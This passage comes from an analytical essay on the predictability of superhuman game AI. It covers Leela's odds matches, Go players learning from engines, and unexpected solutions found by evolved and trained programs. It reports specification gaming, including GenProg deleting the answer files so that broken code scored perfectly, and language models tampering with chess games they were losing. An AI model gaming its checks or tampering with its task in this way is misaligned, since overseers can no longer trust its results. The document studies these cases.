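3. A person who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

A person who can predict a program's decisions can make the same decisions only if the predictions come in time. Someone who needs a year to work out each chess move can in a sense predict the program, but cannot beat anybody in a timed game. The next claim, that equal decisions mean equal intelligence, holds if "smart" refers to the quality of decisions. If a system that makes human-quality decisions a million times faster also counts as superintelligent, people could match every one of its decisions by working slowly,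 even though it is superintelligent.

The definition compares the system with any single person, so the proof doesn't rule out that a thousand specialists, given a month, could predict what one person could not. Championship chess players already prepare with teams.

The proof's most serious limit is that it takes "accurately" predicting a system to mean predicting all of its decisions, so a single missed decision is enough to refute the assumption that a person can do it. The proof would still hold if people predicted 99% of what the system did and the remaining 1% did not matter much. A professional who guessed that AlphaGo Zero's network would play the same move they would have played would often have been right. The proof gives no way to estimate how often people would be wrong or how much their errors would matter.

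Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that we can usually predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the intermediate steps. As a rule of thumb, he proposes that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted. That may hold on average, but it fails for move 37, because someone who knew only the rules of Go would have given that move a higher probability than the network trained on human games did.

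He also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow from the proof without a further premise, that a system can be safe only if somebody can predict its exact actions. A chess program is a small counterexample to that premise, since we can predict that it won't make an illegal move even though we can't predict which moves it will make.

Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given behavior. The theorem applies to unintelligent programs as much as to intelligent ones, so it gives no reason to think that greater intelligence makes a program harder to predict.

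### Running a copy

A commenter on Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle raises an obvious exception. Deep Blue follows a fixed procedure, so a person could work out its exact move by carrying out every step with pencil and paper.

This is true but impractical. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. A person examining one position a minute, day and night, would need about 68,000 years to do the same for a single move. The commenter wonders whether Deep Blue is then better at chess than we are or only faster, but the distinction doesn't help the human in a timed game.

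The objection becomes practical with a second computer. If the program's search has no randomness, anyone with a copy and the same settings can find out what it will play in a given position by running the copy. That person can then also play as well as the program, which is how people cheat at online chess and Go. So the argument behind Vinge's principle still holds if we treat the person and the computer together as the predictor. But the meaning of "unforeseeable" changes, because a move that no human could foresee unaided may be easy to foresee for someone with access to the program.

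A copy of the AI only gives moves for the positions someone enters, and the positions in a future game depend on the opponent. Its output also doesn't include reasons, so its owner would have to query it again after every change in the position.

### Predicting features of play

A forecaster can predict some things that are more detailed than the final result but less detailed than the exact moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has built a statistical model of chess players that makes such predictions. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that uses a strong engine's values for the moves and the player's rating to assign a probability, with error bars, to every legal move in a position. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, a talk on the same approach, explains that adding up these probabilities gives the number of times a player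 should agree with the engine's first choice over a set of games. The model can estimate how many of these moves a particular player will find, but it cannot predict whether the player will find a particular one.

This is an incomplete reply to Vinge's principle, because the model relies on an engine stronger than the players it forecasts, and a strong player predicting weaker ones is consistent with the principle. Better evidence comes from cases where the forecaster is weaker. People who have watched the chess engine Leela play from a bad position know that it will try to keep the position closed, with the pawns locked together, and that it will usually accept a draw by repetition while it is still far behind. They cannot beat it or name its next move, but these forecasts are specific enough for an opponent to use. Yampolskiy cites a parallel from physics, where Israeli and Goldenfeld found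 that some processes have no shortcut for predicting their details but are predictable when described more coarsely.

### The thermostat objection

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter argues that the drive to the airport is unremarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. As with the drive, you can predict the outcome but not the actions, yet nobody would call a thermostat intelligent. Another commenter gives the example of a pinball machine, where nobody can follow the ball's path but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

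The pinball case is different. A reply in the same discussion points out that if you knew the probability of every bounce, you could work out from those probabilities alone that the ball would reach the bottom. A pinball version of RandomBlue, with each bounce drawn at random from your forecast, would end in the same place as the real ball. You can therefore predict the outcome without attributing a goal to anything.

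The thermostat example is harder to dismiss. Suppose you estimate that the heating will be on 40% of the time and replace the thermostat with a device that runs the heating at random 40% of the time. The room will get too cold on a cold night and too hot during a party. As with Deep Blue, the outcome depends on how the actions are connected to the goal, which the forecast of single actions leaves out. The commenter is therefore right that unpredictable actions with a predictable outcome are a sign of a system that corrects its course toward a target, whether or not it is intelligent.

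The thermostat and Deep Blue are hard to predict for different reasons. All of the uncertainty about the thermostat came from the weather and the guests. Anyone who can read the room's temperature knows whether it will turn the heating on. With Deep Blue, you can see the complete position, know its goal and still not know its move. The driver falls in between, since a street map and a traffic report would make most of his turns easy to guess. The forecaster's lack of skill explains the failure only in the chess case. Observing that the moves were unpredictable and the program won is therefore not enough to support the argument from surprising moves, which says that superhuman players surprise us because they are more skilled.

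### Odds games

If a forecaster can be confident about the outcome without knowing the moves, it should be possible to find situations in which the weaker player is sure to win. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, are a way to find out how large a handicap has to be before skill no longer makes up for it. Chess players traditionally value a knight or a bishop at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine.

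Most of the recent data come from versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) traces the engine to ideas in DeepMind's AlphaZero papers. These versions had completed more than a million games on the website Lichess by December 2025. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on computers at his home, chooses their settings and reports most of the results. He has a stake in the project, but he links to many of the games so that others can check them.

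Leela was superhuman at ordinary chess, but Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that its regular networks played worse and worse as more of its pieces were missing. With a bishop gone, a network seemed to judge positions as though the bishop were still on the board. The project then trained special networks for odds games, which Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* introduced in November 2024. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, the training used a model of typical human play, so these networks learned to exploit common human mistakes.

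The engine Leela Chess Zero won lopsided matches against grandmasters at knight odds, starting each game without one of its knights. In December 2024 it played 14 of these games against the American grandmaster Awonder Liang. The forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* gives his international (FIDE) rating as 2687 and describes him as the highest-rated player on record to accept knight odds from an engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six. All six losses came in the ten games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. The next month, the engine scored 8.5 out of 9 with the same clock against Fabiano Caruana, a former world title challenger, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

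Hikaru Nakamura, then number two in the world, played LeelaKnightOdds in May 2025 and lost 14–2. Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) calls this a comparatively good result, because other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games without a win. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds, with very little time on the clock, and lost one at rook odds 9.5–4.5.

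Fast games favor the engine, so the most informative event is one with slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds on 29 November 2025. The humans' average rating was 2166, roughly that of a strong club player or minor master. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and played for prize money under supervision. Leela moved at blitz speed in up to a dozen games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

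| Handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Liang (2687) | 3 min + 2 s in ten of the 14 games | 68% |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 68% |
| Rook | World top-50 players (average 2714) | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem field (average 2166) | 90 min + 30 s | 71% |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 in blitz) | 3 min + 1 s | 41% |
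| Queen | Nakamura | bullet (the fastest category) | 50% |

The second-to-last row comes from a public challenge in March 2026, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that titled players played more than 400 games with three minutes plus one second per move. Only Xiong finished with a winning score, 20–14, and he was behind after his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32.

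Experts knew that a large enough handicap would beat the engine, but they badly underestimated how large it had to be. Kaufman writes that for decades it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer at slow chess. Nakamura expected the step from knight odds to rook odds to matter more than it did. The engines also kept improving. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an early, undated post, put the program's strength at queen odds at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale. By December 2024 the project put it at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control.

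With data, the threshold is fairly easy to estimate. After Jerusalem, Kaufman judged that at slow time controls an even match would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. If he is right, the Elo formula predicts that a 2200-rated player with an extra rook would score about a quarter of the points. People can make this usable forecast without being able to predict Leela's moves. The 2400 estimate is somewhat uncertain, because it is close to Leela's performance rating of 2417 in 17 games against titled players, but the rating for all 31 games is 2321.

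Part of that difference arises because Leela is configured as if every opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap. As a result, it often allows an early draw by repetition when it is behind. Weaker players take the draw while stronger ones play on, which makes Leela's results look better against the stronger group. A forecaster who knew only that Leela plays to win would not have expected so many draws with the weaker players.

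Thinking time matters almost as much as material. Kaufman compared the Jerusalem games with blitz games against the world's top 50, and estimates that humans at rook odds play about 600 rating points better at slow chess than at blitz. The estimate is rough because the two groups of players were very different.

### How a large lead settles the result

In chess theory, a position is won for one side if that side has a way to win against every possible reply, so the winner does not have to predict the replies. With king and queen against a lone king, for example, the side with the queen can force checkmate within ten moves, and a beginner can learn the method in an afternoon. If AlphaZero had the lone king, it would lose to that beginner, even though its king moves would still be hard to predict.

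With an extra rook and most of the pieces on the board, the human also has a won position in principle, but still has to find the winning moves. The engine can recover only if the human makes mistakes. In the Jerusalem games, no human won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost at 90–92%. Leela gradually won back the material until one serious error by the human made the game close, and further small errors decided it.

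A rough forecast of who will win a handicap game against Leela requires the size of the handicap and the human's average error per move, but not the moves Leela will choose. Kaufman estimates that starting without a rook is a disadvantage of about 4 pawns, and starting without a queen about 8. If the human has to survive 40 moves before the game is decided, Leela must gain an average of 0.1 pawns per move to make up for the rook, or 0.2 for the queen. Strong players with plenty of time make smaller errors than that, while weaker or hurried players make larger ones.

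The leading side can also shorten the game by exchanging pieces. Suppose Leela starts without both bishops and both knights. The human then has 39 points of material on the traditional scale and Leela has 27, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. If they trade queens and all the rooks, 20 points remain against 8, and the ratio is 2.5 to 1. Every even trade raises the ratio and leaves the engine with fewer possible moves.

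One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, won in this way at that same handicap. He lost repeatedly, stalemated Leela once and beat it in his ninth game, after about 40 minutes of total play. He gave back some material in return for trades until Leela had only a few possible moves each turn, then checked that he was safe against each one.

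## Solutions that the designers of a game had not thought of

However odd they looked, AlphaGo's and Leela's moves were legal moves by programs built to win, and winning was what the designers wanted. Programs trained in simulations and video games have also surprised people by scoring well without doing what their designers had in mind. Writers often list these cases next to move 37 as examples of machine creativity, but that word covers at least three different things:

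- An unusual move within the intended rules. The designers accept it as a good answer once they see it, as AlphaGo's designers did with move 37.
- A loophole solution inside a simulation. The program scores well by using something the designers left possible without intending it, such as an error in the simulated physics.
- An action that leaves the task. The program succeeds by affecting something outside the game or simulation, such as the files that hold the correct answers or the opponent's computer.

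The dividing lines depend on what the designers wanted, which they had not always decided in advance.

### Hide-and-seek

In 2019 OpenAI described an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. A team of hiders and a team of seekers moved around an arena with randomly placed rooms and walls. The arena also contained boxes and ramps, which the agents could grab, push and lock in place. Neither team could unlock what the other had locked. Each game began with a preparation phase during which the seekers could not move.

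After that phase, the hiders got a reward of +1 at every step if no seeker could see a hider, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite reward. Agents lost points for going too far outside the play area, but nothing in the reward depended on boxes or ramps. The agents learned by self-play, and each acted only on what it could see and remember.

Six strategies appeared in turn:

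1. The seekers chased the hiders, and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them, which gave them a closed shelter.
3. About 75 million games later, the seekers moved a ramp up to the shelter, climbed it and jumped in.
4. After another 10 million games, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before the seekers could move.
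5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to the locked ramps, climbed a ramp onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter. The researchers called this "box surfing".
6. By the end of training, the hiders locked every box before they built their shelter.

Inverse reports that the whole run took nearly 500 million games and five days.

OpenAI writes that it did not know its environment supported some of these strategies. The researchers had thought that locking away the ramps would be the last stage. Bowen Baker, who led the project, told Inverse that box surfing probably surprised them most, and he told Quanta Magazine, "We were not expecting that to happen." Although these are recollections rather than forecasts recorded beforehand, the team had built the arena and chosen its rules, so nobody was better placed to know what it allowed.

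The technology publisher Packt explains in a summary why box surfing worked. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and an agent standing on a box could also grab that box. If it applied the force while holding the box, the two moved together. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because walking means pushing against the floor. The code worked as written, but the designers had overlooked a consequence of the simple way they chose to move the agents, so box surfing is a mild loophole solution.

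Other discoveries relied on simpler faults. Agents could push the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles, removing them from the game. In rare cases, hiders would take a box and run away with it forever, before the designers added the penalty for leaving the play area.

The later strategies also depended on how much play went into each training update. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never learned to lock away the ramps within the number of games OpenAI allowed. A researcher who first tried the game at that scale would have seen no ramp defense, let alone box surfing.

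### Falling towers and deleted files

A year earlier, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) had collected similar stories. In digital evolution, a computer starts with a population of random designs, scores each one with a rule called a fitness function, and copies the best ones with small random changes. It repeats this for many generations. The organizers asked researchers for first-hand accounts and selected 32 stories from 90 submissions. They call the result a "greatest hits" collection, so it shows that many types of surprise happen, but not how often.

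In one of the best-known cases, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and wanted them to walk. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over, which moved them quickly for a few seconds. Sims then changed the simulation so that a creature used up the energy of its initial stance before the scoring began.

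Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. At first he scored each creature by the highest point its center of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole and were tipping over headfirst, which swung their foot up into the air.

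Some surprises in the collection are unusual solutions within the intended rules rather than loopholes. In one experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected the best organisms to take one step too many and lose a few points. One run instead produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end, which impressed the researchers.

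Some programs got high scores without doing their task. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. Many obviously broken candidates suddenly got perfect scores because one candidate had deleted those files, and the test gave every candidate full marks when there was nothing to compare.

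In a 1997 student competition in Texas, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many of its matches by opening with a move an enormous distance away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new stone, ran out of memory and crashed. This case is harder to classify, since the move was legal but won because of a limit on the opponents' computers that has nothing to do with tic-tac-toe.

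In 2025, researchers found that some language models tampered with the game when they were losing at chess, and *Winning at All Cost* (2025) reports similar behavior in tic-tac-toe.

### The Q*bert bug

Q*bert is an arcade game from the 1980s in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, and a level ends once the player has changed the color of all of them. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games by a very basic method from the 1970s:

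1. Start with a network whose 1.7 million parameters are random.
2. Make 798 variants by adding different random noise to the parameters.
3. Let each variant play one game and record its score.
4. Take the 50 variants with the highest scores, average their changes with more weight on the better ones, and apply the result to the network.
5. Go back to step 2.

The method uses only a game's final score. In Q*bert it led to two odd strategies. In the first, the player lures an enemy to the edge of the pyramid and jumps off, and the enemy follows it to its death. The player keeps doing this instead of finishing the level. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player loses a life each time but earns a new one from the points for the enemy. Lehman and colleagues instead describe a known bug in which the game does not count the jump as a lost life. If the first account is correct, the strategy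 uses the game's scoring as written and needs no bug.

In the second, the player completes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. The game does not move on to the next level, but the platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million, about 40 times the previous record of around 24,000. Neither group knows why this happens. Although people had been playing Q*bert for decades, its original developers had never heard of the bug, according to Lehman and colleagues. The developers had, however, worked on a different version of the game.

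Even the network that found this bug could not use it reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, although the games differed only in how long the player stood still at the start. Someone who watched a single game would probably have seen nothing unusual. The other two training runs averaged about 17,000 and 5,000 points, so the outcome of training also depended on luck.

### A circuit that worked as a radio

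Simulated worlds contain only what somebody programmed into them, mistakes included. Paul Layzell evolved circuits in hardware, where no such limit applies. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe how he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but Layzell gave the evolutionary program only ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could connect them in any combination. The program tested every candidate as a real circuit on the board and scored it with

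fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

- a is the strength of the output signal.
- f is the average frequency over 20 samples, taken across 2 milliseconds.
- f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, so their ratio is close to 1 when the frequency is steady.
- f_target is the target frequency and k is a constant. The whole term after a counts only if f is above 60 cycles a second.

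The first term gave some credit for a strong output, even if it was just noise. Layzell added it because random circuits almost never oscillated, so when he rewarded only oscillation, the program had nothing to improve on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Layzell found that some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The signals happened to be steady enough during the 2 milliseconds in which the circuits were scored to earn them a good score.

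Some circuits depended on other objects in the room. One group worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected, because current escaped through it. Several oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighboring workbench. When Layzell simulated one of the working circuits, including all the stray electrical effects he expected, the simulated version did not oscillate.

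Bird and Layzell conclude that such surprises can come from anything physical that reaches a real circuit, and nobody has a list of those things. In a simulation, by contrast, the experimenter decides in advance which parts of the environment can affect a sensor and how. Yudkowsky similarly argues that even a tic-tac-toe program would have options that are not on the board if it could turn its own transistors into a transmitter.

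### Surprise without superior skill

None of these programs was smarter than its designers in any ordinary sense. The method that found the Q*bert bug also played Seaquest, a submarine game, where its player dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon died because it did not respond to its falling oxygen supply. When OpenAI tested its trained hide-and-seek agents on related tasks, they did slightly better than untrained agents on many of them. Agents that could build a shelter in one game could not apply that skill elsewhere without a great deal of further training.

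These programs made a very large number of attempts and had no built-in rules about what was sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that seekers accidentally rode a box once in every million games. The agents played about 270 million games between the appearance of ramp defense and that of box surfing, so the accident would have happened around 270 times. Each time it led to a reward, training would have made it slightly more likely to happen again. A designer who watched a thousand games would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing it once.

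Experience also narrows what people consider. An evolved lens system in the 2018 collection performed twice as well as the best known designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. Engineers had not thought to forbid such a thick lens because none of them would have considered using one.

These cases therefore can't support the claim that superhuman players surprise us because they are more skilled. That claim implies that better preparation would not have helped, but here it clearly did. The designers found box surfing, the falling creatures and the deleted files by running the programs and watching what they did, and most were easy to explain once somebody looked.

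If skill in a game means finding high-scoring strategies, the seekers may have been more skilled than their designers at this particular game. Nobody seems to have tested people against them. But that skill would be limited to one game, and the designers could produce it whenever they liked by running the training, so the gap would be nothing like the one between a novice and Deep Blue.

These cases still show that a program's behavior can be hard to foresee, even below the superhuman level. Simple methods with no understanding of a task can find solutions that its designers had not thought of. The cases provide little evidence about whether more skill makes the problem worse.

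### Foreseeing a kind and foreseeing an instance

Nobody on OpenAI's hide-and-seek team expected agents to ride on boxes, although researchers already knew by 2019 that simulated agents exploit faulty physics. Sims had seen it 25 years earlier, when some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulator's step-by-step calculation of their motion and pushed them through the water. The 2018 collection has a category for programs that exploit bugs, and Jeff Clune, one of its organizers, later gave OpenAI feedback on the hide-and-seek work.

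An instance is a behavior described in enough detail for someone to carry it out, such as "stand on a box, grab it and push yourself toward the shelter". A kind is a description that covers many instances without specifying which will occur, such as "score by exploiting the simulated physics". A forecaster foresees an instance by giving that specific behavior a substantial probability before it happens. If the forecaster gives a substantial probability to some instance occurring, but not to the one that does, they have foreseen only the kind.

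The two probabilities can be very far apart. Suppose a simulation contains 1,000 possible exploits, and training has an independent 0.5% chance of finding each. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A forecaster who knew these numbers would be almost certain that some exploit would turn up, so its appearance would have a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for any particular exploit. Real forecasters don't have the list of 1,000, but they can foresee this kind of behavior because earlier simulations also had exploits.

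Designers who have seen one solution of this kind can still fail to foresee the next. Krcah had watched his creatures turn into towers and changed the scoring to stop it, but the next trick still surprised him. In another case, physicists wanted a carbon structure with very low energy, and the evolved solution put all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next solution violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

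Charles Ofria needed several attempts to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He first tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's fixed inputs. When he varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to do tasks that boosted their speed only some of the time, so many passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by comparing each organism's speed with that of its ancestors while the experiment was running.

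Even a more careful person might not have predicted these solutions. Sims was an expert, and he did not think of the falling creatures, though they seem obvious now. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened.

Move 37 looks different depending on how specifically we describe it:

| Description of the move | Would professionals have expected it? |
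|---|---|
| A legal move | Yes, with certainty |
| A shoulder hit somewhere in the match | Probably, since the move is a standard one |
| A shoulder hit on the fifth line | No |
| A shoulder hit at that exact point on move 37 | No |

So move 37 was a known type of move in an unusual place. Any professional could have listed it among the legal moves, but they rejected it because they had learned that shoulder hits on the fifth line give away too much. Better judgment would have been enough to foresee it. The forecast failed for a different reason in hide-and-seek. Nobody at OpenAI had thought of box surfing, so better judgment alone would not have been enough.

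### How wide a kind can be

One objection is that every instance belongs to some kind if we define the kind broadly enough. Anyone could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would "find some way to win", and the prediction would have been correct whatever they did. If that counts as foreseeing a kind, the idea of foreseeing kinds is worthless.

A forecast of the kind of behavior that will appear is useful only if it could turn out wrong. "The agents will exploit the physics" could have been wrong, because the agents might have kept building shelters and climbing ramps until training ended. The forecaster also has to choose the category beforehand, since anyone can invent one that fits an event after seeing it. Physics exploits meet this condition because the category was in print a year before box surfing.

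A forecast is also more useful if people can act on it without knowing the specific instance. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at simulated solutions regularly instead of trusting the scores, a precaution that works for any physics exploit. Krcah found out about his jumping creatures this way, after their scores had looked like a great success. A forecast that a system will find "some way to win" is too general for anyone to take a precaution against it.

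Narrower categories of unexpected solutions allow more specific precautions but cover fewer cases. A program that checks whether a creature gains energy from nowhere would have caught Sims's twitching swimmers, but not his falling creatures, which used only the energy they had from starting out tall. In hide-and-seek, a check for agents that move without pushing against anything would have flagged box surfing, but also every ordinary movement, because the agents always moved that way.

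Forecasts about kinds of solutions can also fail when people are sure that no solution of a certain kind exists. In 2015 Antoine Cully's team was preparing a six-legged robot to cope with broken legs. They varied the share of time each foot spent on the ground and used digital evolution to search for the fastest way to walk for each combination. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground, and the team assumed this was impossible. The program found a solution in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

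## What human players understood afterwards

Experts can study a surprising move for years after the game. If they come to understand it, they may have been surprised only because they happened not to know something. It becomes much more plausible that better preparation would not have helped if they never understand the move.

### Judging a move before it has worked

Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner to explain strong uncontainability. Someone in the tenth century, asked to guess how people in the twentieth would cool their houses, might suggest building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, because it relies on physical laws nobody knew at the time, such as the relation between pressure and temperature. Even with a complete blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

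An agent is strongly uncontainable in a domain, relative to an observer, if it can win by strategies that the observer would not expect to work even after being told exactly what they are. The observer would need more background facts before expecting them to work. Ordinary uncontainability requires only that the observer cannot think of all the strategies in advance.

To apply the definition to games, researchers could show experts a move before anyone plays it and ask them whether it is good. The experts should not know that a strong program chose the move, because they might just trust the program. They should also see the main continuations, because a single move would be like a blueprint of only part of the machine.

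Move 37 came fairly close to such a test, because the commentators saw it before they knew how the game would end. Several first took it for a mistake, but opinions changed quickly. Kierulf published an explanation the same day, and Fan Hui, by his own account, found the move strange and then beautiful. But everyone knew that AlphaGo had played it, and Kierulf wrote after AlphaGo had won. We can't tell whether they would have come to accept the move from an unknown amateur.

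The comparison with the air conditioner is also imperfect, because an air conditioner relies on laws of nature that were unknown in the tenth century, while Go players know every rule of their game. In the case of move 37, they lacked experience of how much the resulting shapes would be worth 50 or 100 moves later. They could get that experience by playing such positions out, whereas nobody in the tenth century could have run an air conditioner to see what it did.

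### Four degrees of understanding

People can "understand" a program's move to different degrees:

1. They accept it. They believe the move is good because it won, or because an engine gives it a high value.
2. They copy it. They play the same move when the same position arises.
3. They explain it. They can give reasons why it works.
4. They apply it. They use the idea successfully in positions where they have not seen what the engine would do.

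The order isn't strict. A strong player may apply an idea without being able to explain it, and a commentator may give a fluent explanation that is wrong. The last degree is the most useful for judging whether people have learned something, because they can't reach it just by remembering moves or trusting the engine.

Top players accepted early that human knowledge of Go might be wrong. After his match, Lee said that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, went further after losing 3–0 to a later version in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that he said computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

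Human players soon began copying AlphaGo. DeepMind describes a new line that AlphaGo played in the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of corner sequences. Most players would not have considered it, because it gives the opponent a powerful wall of stones in return for territory. AlphaGo then played as if the wall were less valuable than it looked, and possibly a target. Kim Jiseok, one of South Korea's top professionals, tried the line in a tournament game and won. He must have found good moves after the copied sequence ended, but one game can't show that AlphaGo's idea helped him find them.

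Larger datasets also suggest that players copy the programs. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite an analysis that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the program's choices more often over time, and the match rate rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that people copy solutions from the programs and pass them on to one another.

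### Better moves in professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for evidence of more than copying. They analyzed over 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the move it would have chosen itself. The quality of a move is

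quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move leads to a 55% chance of winning and the professional's to 52%, the professional's move scores 97%.

The quality of professional Go play, as measured by KataGo, barely changed from 1950 to 2016 despite players' full-time study. It then rose sharply. But because KataGo is the judge, a player who adopted one of its misjudgments would also appear to improve.

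To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game in the data. After 2016 these novel moves began to come earlier. Their quality also improved more than that of other moves. The regression, which adjusts for the player and the move number, gives the following averages in percentage points, with other moves before superhuman engines as the zero point:

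| | Before superhuman engines | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

Before AlphaGo, professionals' moves that departed from known play were about 0.6 percentage points worse than their other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.1 percentage points, so their new ideas had become almost as good as their familiar ones.

They might have got these new ideas from an engine at home and memorized them. Shin and colleagues ran five checks on this:

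- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the data, so players could not have memorized the whole position. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These improved too.
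- They looked only at novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from engine games to the data, dated just before the arrival of superhuman engines, so that a human who copied one of those sequences would no longer count as novel. The trend hardly changed.

Together these checks make pure memorization of whole sequences unlikely, but they are weaker against memorization of parts. A board position at move 30 may be new as a whole even if each corner contains a sequence the player copied from an engine. A player can also copy the engine's second choice, which the first check would count as the player's own move. The engine games in the last check cover only some of what a professional with a home computer might have seen.

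Shin and colleagues claim only that memorization cannot be the sole explanation, and they leave open whether novelty caused the better moves or just accompanied them. The results are good evidence that professionals applied something they had learned, at least in the first 50 moves, but they don't show which ideas the professionals had understood.

### More complicated games

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, study a feature of play that is harder to copy from a list of moves. They measure "strategic tension", which is high when one move can affect several parts of the board at once. The calculation goes like this:

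1. KataGo estimates who will end up with each point of the board, on a scale from −1 to +1.
2. The method divides the position into groups of connected stones and contested zones, where the owner is still uncertain.
3. It adds a stone at a random empty point, runs KataGo again, and records how the estimates shift around each group and zone. It does this five times.
4. It gives two groups, or a group and a zone, a strong link if they are close together and their estimates shift in a connected way. The link also depends on the size of the zone and on how many empty points the groups touch.
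5. It puts the link strengths in a matrix and takes the largest eigenvalue, a standard measure of how strongly a disturbance can spread through a network.

In professional games, the average tension summed over the first 200 moves was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It then settled above its old level, slightly below that of the engine Leela Zero. The sample contains about 150 games for each four-year period.

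General improvement in skill is unlikely to explain the rise in tension. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners keep getting into messy fights that put many stones at risk. Professional games since 2016 have high tension because the players leave several parts of the board unsettled at once.

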